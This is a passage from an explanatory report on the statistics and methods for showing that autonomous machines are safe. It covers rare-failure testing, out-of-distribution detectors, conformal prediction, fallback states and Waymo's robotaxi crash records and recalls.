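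This is a serious difficulty for the plan to revise the argument in service. When the fleet of parcel robots had one hidden fault, prompt repair cut the expected number of injuries from 18 to 0.06, but it would do much less against 100,000 separate faults. The plan works better if each repair covers many kinds of surprise. After the accident with the drip line, the hospital's engineers made the robot treat a person and anything nearby as one obstacle, which also dealt with oxygen tubes. If each of the 1,000 repairs in the second city removed 100 kinds of surprise, with no overlap, none would be left. Nobody knows how far repairs to learned components generalise in this way.

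### When the setting changes

Evidence from one setting may also be a poor guide to another. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to use a program's reliability in one environment to predict it in a different one, because nobody could measure how much "stress" each environment put on the software. There is, however, a simple upper limit on how much the risk can grow. For any event $A$, such as a collision during an hour's driving,

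$$P_{\text{new}}(A) \le P_{\text{old}}(A) + d,$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance between the settings. This is the largest difference, over all possible events, between an event's probability in one setting and its probability in the other. The inequality follows directly from that definition, provided that the machine would respond to the same situation in the same way in both settings.

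Suppose that engineers have somehow established a risk of $10^{-9}$ per hour. Delivery drones then start landing on pavements, and the robot meets one in an hour out of every million. If nothing else has changed, $d$ is $10^{-6}$, and the limit on the risk becomes

$$10^{-9} + 10^{-6} = 1.001 \times 10^{-6}.$$

The guarantee is now about 1,000 times weaker, and almost all of the new figure comes from the drones. The robot may cope well with them, but the original evidence doesn't show that. Checking that the shift is small enough to ignore brings back the original problem, because somebody would have to watch the new setting for 3 billion hours to be 95% confident that a new situation arises in less than one hour in a billion.

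This limit is pessimistic because it assumes that the machine fails whenever it meets something new. Engineers can calculate a tighter limit when familiar conditions only become more or less common. If the share of rainy hours rises from 10% to 20%, the total variation distance is 0.1, which makes the first limit useless. But no condition has become more than twice as common, so the risk can at most double. A record gathered in one city can therefore transfer quite well to another with the same hazards in different proportions. This method gives no limit for the drones because they were absent before, so their frequency has risen by an infinite factor.

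### Starting from prior confidence

Engineers know more about a car than its mileage before they put it on the road, and the most developed reply to the rule of three uses that knowledge. Ordinary Bayesian inference would require them to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Zhao and colleagues warn that inventing all those probabilities may lead engineers to build in assumptions they cannot justify, and that these assumptions can determine the result when the data contain few or no failures.

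Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The engineers state only that they are, say, 90% confident that the car meets some design goal. Many sets of prior probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer. Let $\theta$ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a goal $\epsilon$, and let $p$ be the less demanding rate that the engineers want to claim. After $n$ failure-free miles, the worst case is

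$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

It arises when a car's failure rate is just above $p$, because a car that narrowly misses the goal is the hardest to tell from an acceptable one.

The formula gives the following distances for a car whose makers aimed for a death rate one hundredth of the human rate and want 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

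| Prior confidence that the car meets its goal | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 95% | None |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 477 million |

Makers therefore need fewer test miles than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million if they have good reason to trust their design, and more if they have little. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which describes the method, also finds that fairly high prior confidence could reduce testing to a feasible amount.

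The method does not make the aviation target feasible. Even with 90% prior confidence that the system meets a goal of $10^{-11}$ failures per hour, a claim of $10^{-9}$ requires about 750 million failure-free hours, a quarter of the original 3 billion. A team that could test for only a million hours would have to be almost 95% confident before testing.

Much therefore depends on the source of the prior confidence, which can be the record of a development method. If a method has succeeded on all $n$ earlier products and we had no opinion about it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it succeeds again at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Reaching 95% takes 18 successes in a row. No maker of driverless cars has 18 earlier designs that all proved far safer than human drivers.

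Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the confidence on guards that don't use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a stop. A well-verified guard makes each mile of experience stronger evidence of safety. But an unforeseen hazard could make both the guard and the main system fail.

The method is most powerful when engineers already have reason to believe that a system contains no faults. Rushby's SRI page gives the example of a system that its engineers are 90% sure is fault-free. After $m$ successful uses, they can be at least about 93% confident that the next $10m$ will also succeed, compared with 9% for someone with no prior opinion. But 90 of those 93 percentage points come from what the engineers believed before the system ran. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states that the software in driverless cars "cannot be expected to be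 fault-free", so this version of the argument may suit a simple guard but not the whole car.

Prior confidence also supports a gradual launch. Rushby points out that a new aircraft type enters service with only a few planes, so flight tests need to justify only the first six months or so. Experience from those months then helps justify the next six, when more planes are flying. Rushby doubts that collecting miles without prior assurance could work this way, because each stage could then justify only another of about the same length. The method also gives the company a reason to stop and investigate early failures before it expands.

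Recent work has made the method more realistic. Zhao and colleagues extended it to cars that have had some accidents, to new software versions and to changes of environment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that when records lack detail, assessors who try to use them cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Its example is a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by allowing a dangerous movement, but many logs may record only that it failed.

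Even a detailed log may not be enough to tell whether the monitor was right to intervene. If it brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually by simulation. Salako and Muhammad also restrict their illustrative evidence to one software version, on dry city streets in daylight, within a narrow range of speeds. Such restrictions make the evidence more relevant but reduce the amount available. If 275 million miles without a death are divided evenly among 100 such sets of conditions, the upper limit on the death rate in each set is 100 times higher than the limit on the average rate.

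### Making rare events common

If the difficulty is that dangerous events are rare, engineers can make them common in a simulator and correct for it afterwards. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Suppose that a certain kind of sudden cut-in by another car happens once in 10 million encounters. Engineers program the simulator to produce it once in ten, which is a million times too often, so they count each resulting crash as a millionth of a crash. If 1,000 simulated encounters include 100 cut-ins and 5 crashes, the estimated crash rate from cut-ins is

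$$\frac{5 \times 10^{-6}}{1000} = 5 \times 10^{-9}$$

per encounter. On the road, the car would have about one such crash in 200 million encounters.

The hard part is deciding which events to make more common, since a crash usually depends on several cars doing particular things at particular moments. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to make this choice. They removed the uneventful stretches from the training data, so the drivers learned only from moments that mattered for safety. They then tested a real automated car on physical test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. They reported that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

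Taken at face value, the higher figure would cut 275 million miles to 2,750 and 3 billion hours to 30,000, which is feasible. But the result applies to the simulated traffic. If real drivers cut in ten times as often as simulated ones, the true crash rate from cut-ins is ten times the estimate. If the simulator never produces a mattress falling off a lorry, accelerated testing can't show how the car handles one. The limit for a change of setting applies here too, with the simulator as the old setting and the street as the new one. To support a claim of $10^{-9}$ using that limit alone, the two would have to match to within about one part in a billion.

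Butler and Finelli calculated that 1.3 years of testing could show that a system making one decision a day meets their flight target, if testers could run each decision in a tenth of a second. They saw little use for this in flight control, where the software handles ten or more inputs a second, and noted that somebody must also determine whether each answer is right. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheaper computers have since made very extensive simulated testing possible. The main doubt is then whether the simulated setting and the program that judges the results are trustworthy. Littlewood and Strigini also deny that their 1993 paper set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

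Accelerated simulation is most convincing when combined with road experience. A few million miles is far too short a distance to measure deaths, but it is enough for a fleet to record how often cut-ins happen. The simulator can then show how often a cut-in leads to a crash. If the recorded frequencies are right to within a factor of two, so is the part of the estimate that depends on them. This works only for hazards that people know about and can simulate. The Good-Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how often other hazards occur.

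Language models can help search for some of the remaining cases. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander have one model propose unusual scenarios and another criticise them. A simulator runs the revised scenarios, and the results guide the next round. The researchers report that this finds more hazards than the baseline methods they compared it with. Engineers can fix the failures it uncovers, but they can't work out the machine's failure rate on the street from the proportion of scenarios it fails, because nobody knows how often those scenarios would occur there.

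## Whether a system can tell that it has left familiar conditions, and what it can then do

Engineers will not discover every strange situation through road experience or simulation before a machine meets it. The machine could still be safe if it recognised each one in time and responded harmlessly. Engineers could then treat an open environment as a structured one with an alarm, and would only have to show that the machine is safe in familiar conditions and that the alarm and the response work.

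Three of the four views need such an alarm. Micro-ODDs need a detector for when the car has left one, proofs against a world model need monitors that check the model's assumptions, and engineers who revise a safety case in service need a way to find out that conditions have changed. The pessimists' case is stronger if nobody can build a reliable alarm.

### Four ways to score strangeness

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score for how unlike the training data it is, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. One common score is the model's own confidence. An image classifier produces a number $z_i$ for each category and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax formula,

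$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

For an ordinary pedestrian, a classifier might produce scores of 5 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 1 for "car", which makes "pedestrian" 94% probable. For a runaway pram, the scores might be 2, 1.8 and 1.5, which makes the highest probability only 41%. A detector that flags anything below 60% would catch the pram. But the probabilities add up to 100%, so they only compare the known categories with one another. A man carrying a mirror might come out as 94% "car" because the mirror reflects a car.

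Other detectors measure distance. The inner layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and similar images usually get similar features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new image's features $x$ lie from the average $\mu$ of the training images, allowing for how much those images vary (their covariance $\Sigma$):

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

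If a single feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 18 is at a distance of 4 standard deviations from the average. If the standard deviation were 8, the same value would be at a distance of 1 and would probably not raise an alarm.

A detector can also use reconstruction error as its score. Engineers train a network called an autoencoder to compress familiar images into a few numbers and rebuild them. It tends to rebuild strange images badly, so a larger error suggests a less familiar image. *AD4AD* (2026), a comparison of anomaly detectors for driving, argues for training detectors only on normal scenes because nobody then has to collect examples of hazards or guess what form they will take. Such detectors can also mark which pixels look wrong, so a car could tell an odd object in its lane from an odd cloud.

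Finally, engineers can train several networks separately and compare their answers. Five networks might estimate that a familiar car is 19 to 21 metres away, but give estimates anywhere from 8 to 50 metres for an overturned caravan. Agreement is less informative than disagreement, because networks that learn from the same data can all make the same mistake.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

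In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) reviewed how detectors like these could support a safety case. They found uses at every stage, from spotting gaps in the training data to monitoring the machine in service, and expect detection to be a vital part of safe autonomy. They also found that some researchers treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, wrongly equating unfamiliar conditions with unsafe ones.

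An unfamiliar scene is not necessarily dangerous. One of the review's examples is a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Black ceilings may make its network very uncertain, although ceiling colour has nothing to do with avoiding a chair. A scene inside the ODD can also be dangerous if the network failed to learn it. A European car might misread a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside its ODD, but it might also misread a European sign that hardly appears in the training data, or one that was in the data but that the network happened not to learn. An alarm that detects only departures from the ODD would catch just the Chinese sign.

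Detectors also do worse on unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones than on obviously strange ones. An unfamiliar object may have the same shape or texture as a familiar one but mean something different to a driver. For instance, a police officer directing traffic looks much like a pedestrian waving to a friend.

Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison in which no scoring method was best across all datasets and models, although the simple confidence score did best overall. They consider the usual ways of approximating a network's uncertainty, including agreement between several networks, inadequate for most safety-critical uses during operation. A detector's run time also matters, because a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 20 metres while the detector spends a second on one image. Very few of the papers they reviewed report run time, and fewer still give the longest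 it could be.

### When detection cannot be learned

Better engineering may fix some of these weaknesses, but others are mathematical. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when a detector that learns only from familiar examples can succeed, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call detection learnable if the detector's expected error approaches the lowest achievable by any detector of its type as the number of examples grows. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs that the problem allows.

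A system cannot learn to detect unfamiliar conditions if the problem allows every combination of familiar and unfamiliar conditions, leaving aside trivial detectors that always give the same answer. The difficulty is that the two can look the same, as when a heap of leaves and a fallen motorcycle under snow produce identical pictures. Whether a robot should flag such mounds depends on how many are motorcycles, and a robot that has encountered only leaves has no data on that.

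Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for any family of detectors that meets three conditions: its flexibility is limited (it has a finite VC dimension), for any input at least one detector in the family flags it as unfamiliar, and there is no upper limit on how many inputs a detector in the family may accept as familiar. The training examples leave gaps between them, and they don't show which gaps are also familiar.

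For standard fully connected networks, detecting unfamiliar inputs that do not overlap with familiar ones is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital camera images meet this condition, since an image made of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, can take about $10^{362{,}500}$ forms. But the theorem guarantees success only as the number of examples grows without limit, so it gives little assurance about a detector trained on ten million images.

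The result is limited to the worst case over a wide range of possible worlds. Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in meaning and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the paper, extends the theorems to AUC, a common measure of how well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

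Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, clarify when a detector can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Learning can fail even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, however flexible the detector is. But if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one, the detector can simply accept any input within $\tau$ of a training example and flag everything else. This rule never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples fill in the familiar region. The number of examples it needs can be known in advance only if the familiar inputs all lie within a region of known size.

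Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmarks happen to contain such a gap. A street is not guaranteed to contain one, and anyone relying on the rule there would have to justify a value for $\tau$ between waving pedestrians and police officers.

### 527 alarms for one surprise

Even a detector that does well in tests will raise mostly false alarms if unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose that 1 scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar scenes and 5% of familiar ones. A million scenes then include 100 unfamiliar ones, of which it flags 95, and 999,900 familiar ones, of which it flags 49,995. The probability that an alarm is real is

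$$\frac{95}{95 + 49{,}995} \approx 0.0019,$$

or about 0.2%. That is one real alarm in 527.

The parcel robot, with 200 encounters a day, would raise about ten false alarms every day and one real alarm every 53 days. For half of its alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01% while the detection rate stayed at 95%. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more unfamiliar scenes.

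How much false alarms matter depends on how the machine responds to them. Suppose that carrying on through an unfamiliar encounter injures someone once in 1,000 times, and stopping always prevents this injury. Since only one alarm in 527 is real, the machine has to stop 527,000 times, on average, to prevent one injury. Stopping at every alarm therefore reduces harm only if a stop injures someone less than once in 527,000 times. A light robot that halts on a wide pavement might meet that standard, but a car that brakes on a motorway almost certainly wouldn't.

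Alarms that only alert engineers are less of a problem. A fleet of 500 such robots would produce about 5,000 alarms a day, nine or ten of them real. Engineers could not study every recording closely, but they could start with those that scored highest. A detector this weak is still useful to those who want to revise the safety argument while the robots are in service.

### A promised miss rate and what it costs

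Engineers often set a detector's threshold by trial and error, but conformal prediction can set it with a mathematical guarantee. In its best-known form, a classifier gives a set of possible labels instead of one, and the set contains the right label with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The National Academies illustrate this with three increasingly difficult photographs of a fox squirrel, each with a set of labels that includes "fox squirrel".

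Luo (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, applied the method to warning systems. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Engineers collect $n$ situations that turned out to be dangerous.
2. Any model, good or bad, gives each one a danger score.
3. The engineers set the alarm threshold at the lowest of these scores, so that the alarm would have sounded in all $n$ situations.
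4. The next dangerous situation is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n+1$ scores. The alarm fails only if the new situation scores lowest, which has a probability of at most $1/(n+1)$.

With 99 recorded situations, the method can guarantee a miss rate of 1%. Guaranteeing a rate of one in a million takes 999,999 situations, and with fewer, the system can keep that guarantee only by sounding the alarm all the time. The method still needs relatively few examples by statistical standards. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022), a survey, reports that the number needed for a miss rate of $\epsilon$ grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon$, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for the alternative it describes. The survey also reports that in Luo's experiments with driver alerts and robotic grasping, the guarantee held and fewer than 1% of alerts were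 false.

But Luo points out that dangerous situations are hard to collect. If 1 encounter in 10,000 is dangerous, collecting a million dangerous ones requires 10 billion encounters, which would take the fleet of 500 parcel robots about 274 years. A shorter record supports a weaker guarantee, much as under the rule of three.

The guarantee also requires the new situation to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that reordering them all would not change the probability of the sequence. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition. The guarantee is therefore weakest for kinds of danger that did not exist when the engineers collected their examples, which the alarm is meant to detect. It also applies only to the average over all conditions. If 90% of dangerous situations occur by day and the alarm catches 99.9% of those, it can catch as few as 91% at night and still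 achieve 99% overall.

Engineers can calibrate a detector on familiar conditions, which are plentiful. Christensen and colleagues do this when they build an operational design domain (ODD) from recorded data, setting its boundary so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of familiar conditions. This limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar conditions the boundary lets in. They also avoided neural networks as detectors, because a learned detector would need its own assurance and, in their approach, its own ODD.

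A learned detector also faces a difficulty that the National Academies raised, which is that nobody can check before deployment whether its training data vary in all the ways that matter. If every training image came from a flat city, for example, the network's features may hardly respond to slope, so a steep hill would get a low score. Engineers could test the detector on hills only if they thought of hills, and then they could have included them in the training data. The Academies want developers to collect data on new conditions after deployment and retrain the system to handle them. Retraining can help the system with later hills, but only if someone notices that it has encountered one.

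### Can general knowledge help?

People recognise a sofa on a motorway as a problem without any training on sofas. Foundation models, trained on huge and varied collections of text and images, might do the same by using general knowledge about sofas and motorways instead of measuring how far an image lies from a car's own training data.

Hodge and colleagues cite an experiment in which CLIP, a model that matches images with text, recognised with over 90% accuracy unfamiliar images that closely resembled familiar ones. It needed only the names of the unfamiliar categories, but somebody had to supply them. They also warn that a foundation model's training data may already include the supposedly new test examples. Such broad training helps in service, but it makes the test a poor guide to how the model handles something truly new. Fine-tuning the model for a particular task can also reduce its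 ability to cope with unfamiliar inputs.

More recently, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor for self-driving cars in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*. Unlike most detectors, it checks whether the car behaved appropriately, however odd the scene. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, receives part of a video and predicts what the car should do. Software then compares this prediction with what the car did. The researchers used 235 artificially generated clips to compare this method with a version that judged each video in a single step.

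| | Two-step monitor | Single-step version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| Inappropriate behaviour flagged | 77.3% | 53.6% |
| Appropriate behaviour wrongly flagged | 12.0% | 7.2% |

The monitor clearly did better with the steps separated, but it still missed nearly a quarter of the inappropriate behaviour. If a car behaved inappropriately in 1 scene in 10,000, only about one alarm in 1,550 would be real. The comparison also uses movement the car has already made, so this version is better suited to finding faults afterwards than to preventing a crash.

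General knowledge does not guarantee that a system will react to an object in its path either. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark from the University of Limerick and Valeo, tests this on six driving systems built on large pretrained models. The systems reacted weakly, often barely at all, although they do very well on ordinary driving benchmarks. After a short period of extra training on edited scenes, one of them braked much better, including for objects that were not in the new training data and in fully real scenes, and its normal driving suffered little. Although the systems coped poorly without such training, this result suggests that one repair can cover many kinds of surprise, which is encouraging for the plan to revise systems in service.

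It can also be unclear whether a model has recognised a hazard or only something unusual. Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard or Anomaly?*, point out that tests usually ask only whether a scene is safe or unsafe. A model can pass such a test by flagging anything unusual, but it would then flag a man in a penguin costume and miss an ordinary-looking puddle under a live cable. They test for hazards and anomalies separately, and find failures that the usual question can hide.

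In *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, Richards (2026) degraded road images in various ways and measured the change in a hazard score based on CLIP, a vision-language model. Most kinds of damage led to missed hazards, while blocking part of the view caused false alarms. A hazard alarm of this kind may therefore fail to sound when the car's own vision system is also performing worst.

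Distance and speed add to the difficulty. *Vision and Language* (2026) describes a set of dashcam videos in which many hazards, such as animals and debris, fill less than 50 by 50 pixels, about 0.1% of a high-definition image, when a driver begins to react. Large language models can also be too slow to run as often as a car's planning software. Both problems may shrink as models and chips improve. Even then, there would still be no specification for "strange in a way that matters", so evidence about these models would still be statistical, with the same limits as any other test record.

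### Somewhere safe to go

Even if a machine can reliably detect that it has left familiar conditions, it still has to respond. A car that cannot safely continue usually moves to what is called a minimal risk condition. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, which defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. If the remaining risk is above the accepted threshold, the condition is not a safe state, even if it is the best one available.

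How good the best available state is depends heavily on the machine.

| Machine | Usual fallback | What it has to know about its surroundings | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm in a work cell | Stop and lock the brakes | Almost nothing | The arm stops with a part half-fitted |
| Car in a live lane | Stop in the lane or pull over | What is behind it and whether the roadside is clear | Another driver hits it |
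| Aircraft | Keep flying, then land | Terrain, other traffic, weather and a usable runway | It runs short of fuel or options |
| Underwater vehicle | Drop a weight and float up | Whether ice, a ship or a structure is overhead | It gets caught on a cable or surfaces in front of a ship |

An alarm that signals unfamiliar conditions is nearly sufficient for a robot arm, because the arm can stop whatever the cause, and a false alarm loses only a little production. An aircraft cannot stop in the same way, but altitude gives it time, and instruments, maps and radio provide much of the information needed to fly it safely. An underwater vehicle in open water is usually safe if it floats upwards, though it may take several minutes to surface. Under an ice sheet or inside a flooded tunnel, floating upwards traps it against the ice or the tunnel roof.

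The car is the hardest of the four to make safe. If a car stops for ten minutes in a motorway lane that carries 1,000 vehicles an hour, about 167 drivers have to notice and avoid it. If just 1 in 100,000 of those encounters ends in an injury, about one stop in 600 injures someone. By the earlier assumption, carrying on through an unfamiliar scene injures someone only once in 1,000 times, so stopping would be the worse choice even if every alarm were real. These figures are illustrative, and stopping on a quiet 20 mph street is much safer, but they show why "if in doubt, stop" is not a general rule for cars.

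Pulling over would usually be better, but the car then has to find a clear stretch of roadside and cross to it without hitting a cyclist. It has to do this with a perception system that may be unreliable, which is why the alarm went off. Once the car has left its ODD, it is also driving in conditions it was not designed for. Detection alone therefore does not restore the guarantee where no state is safe without knowledge of the surroundings. The car also needs a way to perceive the roadside that still works when its normal perception may not, and engineers have to assure this backup like any other guard.

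Software that devises a fallback on the spot has a similar problem. Hodge and colleagues describe FORTRESS, a 2025 system that uses foundation models to plan an escape while a robot is moving. It counts a plan as safe if the plan avoids known failure states, so it can miss unknown ones. A remote human operator may understand the scene better, but the car still needs its own fallback in case the connection drops.

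One remedy is to choose routes with safe places to stop. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a study of how cars leave a minimal risk condition, suggests that a car should not drive where its fallback could end in an unacceptable state, even if it can drive there. That might exclude long tunnels, narrow bridges and motorways without a hard shoulder. The study also notes that a stop on the shoulder may become unsafe as traffic changes, so the car should stay there no longer than necessary. Restricting routes restores some of the structure of a work cell but reduces the service area, and roadworks can still close a shoulder overnight.

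Milder responses require less knowledge of the situation. If a car slows from 20 to 15 m/s when an alarm sounds, its braking distance at 4 m/s² falls from 50 to 28 metres. Slowing modestly is usually much less dangerous than stopping in a live lane, so it can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false. Slowing reduces the risk from most things the car might misinterpret, but it doesn't set an upper limit on that risk.

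## What driverless cars in open traffic have shown

Robotaxis are the largest test so far of whether all these methods together can make a machine safe on open streets. The streets are only partly open, because the operators choose the cities, map the roads in advance and employ people who can advise a car remotely. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, provides nearly all the usable evidence because its rivals publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive.

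### Waymo's own figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
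| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| An airbag went off in the Waymo (or the human driver's car) | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The figures for human drivers come from police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles. Waymo leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

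The reductions are too large to be luck. Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, Waymo had about 3 and human drivers would have had about 58. If we take the human rates as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 79% to 85% for injury crashes and 85% to 99% for crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

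Waymo produced these figures about its own cars, but the crash counts come from reports that the regulator requires, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Waymo's researchers have also published their method in peer-reviewed papers. The 2025 paper covers 56.7 million miles, over which Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the benefit doesn't come mainly from Waymo's cars being newer.

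### What independent researchers found

The main independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Crash records are hard to compare because driverless-car companies had to report even scrapes, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

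The study counted 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes as meeting or possibly meeting that standard. That is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Crashes that injured someone were 81% rarer. The study is a preprint and relies on mileage that Waymo supplied, but it uses its own benchmark for human drivers.

The two analyses differ most over San Francisco. Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes there, while Teoh and colleagues' rates imply 76% fewer. For police-reportable crashes of all kinds, Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer. Police there may record fewer minor crashes, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. More than half of the recorded crashes involving human drivers in San Francisco caused an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix.

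The injury crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco also differ greatly, with 6.71 per million miles in Waymo's benchmark and 1.27 in Teoh and colleagues'. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains nearly all of the difference between the benchmarks in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco it raises 1.27 only to 1.87. Much of the remaining difference is probably due to geography, since Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area and Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive.

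Waymo calls its data "unequivocal" and says its cars avoided 841 injury crashes. About 500 of those are in San Francisco. With a human crash rate of 1.87 there, the total number avoided would fall to about 440, and the overall reduction would fall from 82% to 71%. Waymo's benchmark may well be fairer for the streets its cars use, and 71% would still be a large benefit. But the estimated benefit depends a good deal on how Waymo adjusts for location.

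Driverless cars are also often empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared driverless crashes with human-driven ones across all the companies that report them. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones, but when the driverless car had passengers, the share rose to 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole benefit.

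Jang also found a weakness in the crash descriptions, which the companies write themselves. A language model that read them identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was. Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of description, though human readers may be harder to mislead.

Critics also ask whether the average human driver is the right comparison, since it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls this bar "way too low" in its headline. Teoh and colleagues likewise say that a driverless service is not "safe" just because it crashes less often than people do. Waymo would find it hard to use a stricter benchmark, because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

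### Are there enough miles for a claim about deaths?

Waymo says its cars haven't driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths, and it doesn't report deaths separately. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show that driverless cars match human drivers on deaths, but their figure assumes no deaths over that distance and uses the national average death rate for human drivers.

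Local figures allow a better comparison. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Waymo had none in its 50 million miles there, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance.

At the same rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo's count of about three crashes involving serious injury or death includes any fatal crashes it has confirmed from police reports. If none of them was fatal, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have so few fatal crashes only about 0.25% of the time. If all three were fatal, it would do so about 15% of the time, so luck could explain the result. Many versions of the software drove these miles over several years, so even a clear result would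 describe their average safety rather than that of the current version.

### Failures that testing had not removed

Waymo's cars kept a low crash rate but continued to fail in ways that testing had not caught. In April 2026, an empty car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, and the company recalled 3,791 vehicles. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), a software issue had led some cars to drive into standing water.

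This looks like a gap in the list of conditions. Flooding is foreseeable in Texas, but an entry such as "wet road" would cover both a puddle and a flooded underpass. The car may also be unable to tell the two apart, because cameras and lidar detect the surface of muddy water much better than its depth.

**School buses.** American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. The school district in Austin recorded 19 cases. In one, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What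 happens now?* (2025), schools in Atlanta reported six more.

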